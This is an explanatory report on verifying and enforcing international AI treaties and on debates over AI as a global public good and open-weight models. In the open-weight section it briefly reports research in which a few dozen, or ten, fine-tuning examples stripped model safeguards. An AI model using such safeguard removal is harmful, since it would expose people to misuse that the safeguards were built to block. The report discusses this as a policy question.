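Adding layers produces more false alarms as well as more detections. If each of six independent layers has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about an honest country in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%. Requiring alarms from at least two layers cuts this to about 3%. If each layer detects half of real violations, the same requirement lowers the detection rate from 98% to 89%. Governments could therefore investigate after an alarm from one layer, but wait for an alarm from a second before imposing a penalty.

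Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses to ambiguous evidence, each more costly than the last. If the suspect were Tarn, the hypothetical company with 20,000 AI chips, the verifier could:

1. ask Tarn to explain. Arms control treaties have used standing commissions of experts for this.
2. investigate the suspicious data centre more closely, with more random checks and interviews.
3. let the compliance tests reveal more than "pass" or "fail", and let more people read Tarn's declarations. Tarn's own staff would go first, and inspectors might eventually read its code.
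4. demand that Tarn switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.
5. seek part of the penalty for a proven violation.

The last step is meant to deter a country from dividing one large violation into many small, ambiguous ones. At $2 per chip-hour, switching off the chips would cost Tarn about $960,000 a day, even if it were innocent.

Investigators would also have to work out who was responsible. Tarn might have cheated without its government's knowledge, or a customer might have misused chips Tarn rented out. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. A failure to report would then be evidence that they were involved.

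### Punishing a proven violation

Other countries could respond to a proven violation by ending their own compliance, imposing sanctions, stopping chip sales to the violator, withdrawing security guarantees or attacking its data centres. Baker and colleagues list these options but do not assess which would work. Koopmanschap and Barten do not go beyond detection, and Harack and colleagues leave most forms of enforcement out of their report. This is a serious gap because detection alone does not deter cheating.

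Ending compliance is the simplest threat, but it would restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. Sanctions are less dangerous but slow, and a secret project might finish before they had any effect.

Sabotage or a military strike could stop a training run quickly, but only if the attacker knew where it was. Once training had finished, the violator could have copies of the weights elsewhere. An attack based on a false alarm could start a war. Threatening to attack data centres would also give countries a reason to bury or scatter them, which would make verification harder.

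Harack and colleagues think the risk of a surprise attack might be lower if an agreement covered training but did not restrict weapons that use AI. Training would take place in large, exposed data centres, but many of the weapons would survive a first strike, so an attacker could not expect to disarm its rival. This works only if both sides believe that the balance of power shifts through training new models, not through running existing ones. That is harder to believe now that existing models do much of the work of AI research.

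A less dangerous option is to penalise a government for leaving the agreement. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals gradually move some of their chips to data centres in neutral countries. A government that broke the agreement could then lose access to those chips without anyone attacking its territory. The rivals would first have to trust the host countries.

### Could the verifier abuse the system?

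A verifier could use its access to steal secrets. Harack and colleagues warn that 1,000 power readings a second from one AI chip can leak data even if the chip uses Confidential Computing. The experiments that were best at recognising hidden training took ten million readings a second. Measuring the total power used by a larger group of chips is much safer but reveals less about violations, so more precise monitoring may increase the risk of spying.

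The tests could leak secrets too. A verifier could include a question that reveals whether a military model recognises a certain type of camouflage, and then use the answer in a war. The prover would want to inspect the test first, but seeing the questions could help it cheat. Harack and colleagues suggest asking experts from neutral countries to examine the tests, or checking them with other software that both sides can read, but they do not claim to have solved the problem.

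Sensors and taps might contain hidden parts for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one simple, public design, take apart a random sample of the devices, and physically limit what the rest can send out. A country could also give the verifier a hash of sensitive information now and reveal the information later, when it is less useful to a rival, but a lie would then go unnoticed for longer.

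Baker and colleagues also worry that verification could concentrate power and hold back innovation. To limit these risks, they rely on shared control over any enforcement built into the chips and on monitoring only the largest users. Monitoring only the largest users will be hard to sustain if the compute needed for a violation continues to fall. By their calculation, 100 high-end gaming processors have about as much computing power as 33 H100s. Inspectors verifying the use of even a few dozen AI chips would therefore have to make sure that nobody was secretly assembling a hundred gaming processors, which anyone can buy.

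## How does preventing catastrophe differ from treating AI as a public good?

Verification is meant to stop people from doing dangerous things with AI. Many governments instead want international agreements to help them get and use AI. Supporters of both aims call what they want a "global public good", but they mean different things by it.

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from benefiting from it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. The standard example is a lighthouse, which warns every ship in sight, including those whose owners have paid nothing towards it. School meals are good for the public but are not a public good in this sense, because a school can turn a child away and two children cannot eat the same meal.

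*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes the goods that fail this test. A private good, such as an oil reserve, fails both parts. A club good, such as a satellite network, can serve more people without running short, but its owner can keep people out. Anyone can catch fish in the open ocean, but every catch leaves fewer.

### Applying the test to AI

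| | Can someone keep others out? | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that a company keeps on its own servers | Yes | Not the model itself, though each answer takes chip time | Club good |
| Model with published weights | No | No | Public good |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Safety knowledge | Only while it is secret | No | Public good once published |
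| Absence of a global AI catastrophe | No | No | Public good |

Computing power is the part of AI that is most clearly not a public good, because two laboratories cannot use the same hour on the same chip. This also limits what free models can do for poorer countries, since anyone can download the weights but a country still needs chips to run them.

Preventing a catastrophe is a global public good only if the catastrophe would have affected the whole world. A treaty that prevented an AI-assisted pandemic would also protect the countries that refused to sign it. Preventing a cyberattack on one country's power grid mostly benefits that country, so it has its own reasons to pay for prevention.

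### What people mean by the phrase

The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 called AI safety a global public good. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI itself as "an international public good that benefits humanity." In an independent translation by Sinocism, AI "can also serve as" such a good. The weaker wording is more accurate, since a model becomes a public good only when its developer publishes it.

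Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN, also treats making AI a public good as a goal. As co-chair of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, he called for "transforming artificial intelligence into a global public good", according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) from the ITU, the UN's agency for digital technologies. Blomquist and colleagues list seven things that people have proposed treating as the public good, including shared scientific knowledge, human control over decisions, and an equal capacity to develop AI.

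Stretching the term like this makes it less useful. Anomaly (2009), a review of economist Scott Barrett's book on global public goods, *Why Cooperate?*, criticises Barrett for counting the protection of human rights as such a good. Anomaly argues that the concept is useful because it identifies results that everyone wants whatever their moral views, and that it loses this use when people apply it to whatever they think desirable. An equal capacity to develop AI may well be desirable, but it depends on scarce chips and trained staff, so somebody has to decide who gets them.

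### Who has to act?

Barrett sorts global public goods by whose effort supplies them. The examples here come from Anomaly and from a table in a post by AI Impacts (2016):

- **Best single effort:** one capable country is enough, as in deflecting an asteroid.
- **Weakest link:** every country has to act, as in eradicating polio.
- **Combined effort:** the total matters, as in protecting the ozone layer.
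- **Mutual restraint:** countries have to refrain from something, such as using or testing nuclear weapons.

Safety research depends mostly on the best single effort. Suppose a new safety method would cost $100 million to develop and would be worth $30 million to each of ten countries. Together they would gain $300 million, but no country would pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for another to pay. A shared fund would solve this. If the method were worth $150 million to one of them, that country would pay for it without the fund, and the others would benefit for free.

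The method also has to be public. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6%. One developer finds a way to halve its own risk. If it keeps the method secret, the total falls only to 9.1%. If it publishes the method and the other nine adopt it, the total falls to 4.9%. This works without inspections, provided developers lose little by using the method. If it made models slower or less useful, developers would be tempted to skip it, and somebody would have to check that they were using it.

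Restraint works differently. Suppose the ten developers agree to stop their most dangerous work, which would cut each one's risk to 0.1% and the total to 1%. If one secretly carries on as before, the total is 1.9%. If it instead uses the others' pause to race ahead, and its own risk rises to 10%, the total is 10.8%, higher than before the agreement.

It is also harder for a government to prove that it did not train a forbidden model than that it paid for safety research. It can point to published results as evidence of the research, but it has to account for all its chips to show that it did not train the model. This is why a promise not to train a model needs checks that research funding does not.

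Blomquist and colleagues apply three of the four types to AI safety. They see shared testing standards as a combined effort, basic monitoring in every country as a weakest link, and breakthroughs such as mathematical proofs that software is safe as a best single effort. They leave out mutual restraint, although agreements to limit AI depend on it most.

### Proposals to share AI

China's 2025 plan is mainly about spreading AI. It calls for more data centres and clean power, open-source software communities, shared data, and joint laboratories and training for developing countries. The section on safety covers testing for risks, sharing information about threats, and responding to emergencies. It sets no limit on how powerful a model may be and does not mention inspections.

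China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in July 2026. The organisation's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also offered 30 countries an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. The training places average 1,000 a year across all developing countries, so they would help some officials and engineers but would not change which countries can build advanced AI. Xi also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept",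 probably a reference to American limits on chip sales, which are a model for several of the proposals to control AI hardware.

Other governments want more than access to finished products. In their summary of the Geneva meeting, published in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs say that countries need to build "capacity, not access alone", and they point to gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions. According to the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres announced a network for sharing training and expertise and pressed for a Global Fund for AI.

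Public ownership would give governments more control than a training course would. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends that groups of countries pool their computing power and expertise to depend less on the United States and China. It cites the European Union's AI Continent Action Plan and an African initiative to build models in African languages and charge for services in local currencies. Computing time is limited, so the members would still have to agree on how to divide it.

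Some advocates want a joint AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, which its member states fund together and which publishes its results. If the laboratory published its models, they would be public goods. Members could also verify its activities fairly easily, because their own scientists would work there. But it would prevent a catastrophe only if it replaced dangerous national projects. Otherwise, it would be one more developer at the frontier. If members had to give up their own projects, each would want proof that the others had done so.

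### What the UN consultation found

The UN began consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups in January 2026 to prepare for the Geneva meeting, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. The ITU reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

This does not show that governments reject safety. The OECD's reply (2026) shows that the questionnaire asked respondents to choose up to four priorities from a list, so a government could choose safety along with other priorities. The safety option was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which covers biased software and faulty medical tools as well as catastrophes.

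The respondents were not a representative sample of world opinion either. According to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, more than half of the written contributions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society was the largest group. The result is still good evidence that many governments would judge an agreement partly by what it offered them.

Some richer countries also put growth first. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a "pro-growth approach" to AI, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

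### The two approaches compared

The think tank Strategic Foresight Group proposes a narrow form of catastrophe prevention. Its planned agreement would cover cyberattacks on critical systems, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators cannot control, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). It would apply to models that are trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP or more and are far more capable than earlier ones. Experts still disagree about loss of control, although the article says that nobody disputes the four risks. The proposal shows that an agreement to prevent catastrophe would need to say little about who gets to use AI.

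| | Preventing catastrophe | AI as a public good |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A few developers could cause harm that crosses borders | Most countries lack the chips, skills and influence to benefit from AI |
| Beneficiaries | Everyone, including countries that contribute nothing | Mainly people and countries that now lack access |
| Typical measures | Limits, tests before release, inspections | Published models, shared computing, training, funds |
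| Who bears duties | Mainly leading developers and their governments | Mainly countries and companies with technology or money to share |
| What counts as success | No catastrophe happens | More countries can use, adapt and govern AI |

Success is much easier to measure when AI is treated as a public good. A fund can count the engineers it has trained and the computing time it has provided, but there is no similar way to count prevented catastrophes. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% a year, there would be a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. If an agreement cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, that chance would rise to 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very little evidence that the agreement had worked, and governments would have to judge it by whether countries kept the rules.

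The two approaches can agree on which countries should do the most. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a submission to the UN consultation, asks for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which every country has duties but rich countries have heavier ones. Applied to AI, this principle would put the heaviest duties on the United States and China, as would most plans to prevent a catastrophe. Smaller countries would still have to help look for hidden data centres, because a developer could put one wherever nobody was checking.

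### Should anyone be able to download a powerful model?

The two approaches conflict most sharply over open-weight models, whose weights are published. Publishing a model makes it a public good, which means nobody can keep it from a terrorist.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues for openness from the perspective of countries that cannot train their own models. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered chips suited to AI. The United States and China had almost half of the cloud regions with such chips. A country without these chips can still download a small model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to its own languages and laws, without sending its citizens' data to a foreign company.

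Gomes also argues that restrictions would push people towards smugglers, unsupervised providers and unapproved tools, where nobody can see what they are doing. The evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people get around bans on chips and office software, but they are weaker evidence about a ban on publishing model weights, because an unpublished model is much harder to obtain than a chatbot that an employer has blocked.

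Supporters of restriction argue that publishing a model is permanent and that users can remove its safeguards. Gomes acknowledges that the UK AI Security Institute found a few dozen training examples were enough to do this in minutes, but replies that closed models have the same weakness. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own service for customising models to weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

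OpenAI can still close a customer's account, screen the examples that customers submit or withdraw the service, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Verification would not help much either, because most of the proposed systems would miss the small number of chips needed to run a copy.

Gomes would keep the weights open and put the controls in the chips, with an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency in charge. The chip features still need years of work, and smaller models already run on home computers that would not have them. This plan could make open weights safer later, but it does not justify publishing a dangerous model now.

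The argument for openness is strong for most models. By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million of them, and few are likely to give anyone a dangerous new ability. The argument is weakest for a model that would substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, since the harm could fall on the same countries that openness is meant to help. A reasonable rule would be to test the most capable models before anyone publishes them and withhold those that cross an agreed threshold until defences are ready. In the meantime, countries without their own advanced AI could use the withheld models through a monitored service at a subsidised price. Gomes thinks this would keep more activity where auditors can see it.

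This rule would be hard to agree on. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese and only months behind the best closed ones, so governments would have little time between the first sign of a dangerous ability and its release in an open model. China would also bear much of the burden. Its open models have had more than 10 billion downloads, according to the state media report *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). The 2025 plan does leave some room for compromise, because it calls for the open flow of only "non-sensitive" technology.

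### Shared responsibility and blurred duties

In a March 2025 study, Blomquist and colleagues examined whether it helps to call AI safety a global public good. The study came from the University of Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and partners including Chinese universities. The researchers compared public statements and drew on earlier work about climate, health and nuclear safety. They offered questions for further research and did not recommend particular policies.

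They find it useful to treat AI as a public good because this explains why companies spend too little on safety. A company pays the whole cost of its precautions but shares the benefit with the rest of the world. The idea also gives governments a reason to fund safety research and to coordinate.

Blomquist and colleagues mainly warn that when everyone shares a duty, nobody may feel responsible for it. Only a few companies and governments can build the most advanced AI, so there is a clear moral case for holding them responsible. If safety becomes the task of all humanity, a leading developer can delay its own precautions by citing the need for a global effort. Blomquist and colleagues therefore suggest building up from national rules, as countries did with nuclear and aviation safety, to keep each party's duties clear.

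A second problem is that some safety knowledge also makes AI more capable. A better way to see how a model works inside might help inspectors find a hidden danger and also help engineers build a stronger model, so governments might refuse to share it with a rival. The study lists safer things to share, including test procedures, plans for responding to accidents, and ways to shut a system down. Research on making advanced models reliably follow human intentions may matter more for preventing a catastrophe, but it is harder to separate from research that makes models more powerful.

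The third concern is fairness. Developing countries may see safety rules as a way to keep them behind, as many saw early limits on emissions. Training their engineers could reduce this suspicion and serve both approaches. A government whose engineers can test models and inspect data centres can use AI more safely and check compliance with an agreement without relying on American or Chinese experts.

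### Access in return for accepting limits

Governments could also offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that accept limits. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, countries that gave up nuclear weapons were similarly promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. For AI, the Venice signers suggest making market access depend on meeting global safety standards, and the strictest proposed treaty would generally reserve AI chips for its members.

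Such an offer can make cheating less attractive. Earlier, a country that would gain *G* by cheating undetected and lose *L* if caught needed a chance of detection above *G* / (*G* + *L*) to deter it. If it would also lose benefits worth *B* when caught, the threshold falls to

*G* / (*G* + *L* + *B*).

If a country would gain as much by cheating as it would lose by being caught, with *G* and *L* both 1, the threshold is 50%. If it would also lose benefits worth 4 when caught, the threshold falls to 17%. For a country with a *G* of 10, the same benefits lower it only from 91% to 67%. The offer therefore works best on countries that had little to gain from cheating.

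A conditional reward also works only if somebody can take it away. A supplier can withhold chips it has not yet delivered, and a company can cut off computing time and accounts on its servers. Nobody can take back published model weights, because a country that breaks the agreement keeps its copy. A public good cannot serve as a conditional reward, so developers who give away more AI unconditionally have less left to bargain with.

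The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, shows how this can work. Countries that stayed out of the treaty would still benefit from the ozone layer, but the treaty could restrict their trade. Once enough countries had joined, refusing to comply became expensive. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change limited the emissions of only 38 wealthy countries, which left more than 150 others free to benefit without contributing. Anomaly points out that the ozone treaty was also much cheaper to obey, because industry had affordable substitutes for the banned chemicals. Developers have no comparable substitute for training larger models, so limits on AI would probably be closer to Kyoto in cost.

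The countries whose cooperation matters most are the hardest to reward with shared benefits. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel cited by Tanner and colleagues. Neither needs anyone else's permission to use advanced AI. Sharing the benefits could persuade other countries to admit inspectors and refuse to host secret data centres, but the United States and China would each still need proof that the other was complying.
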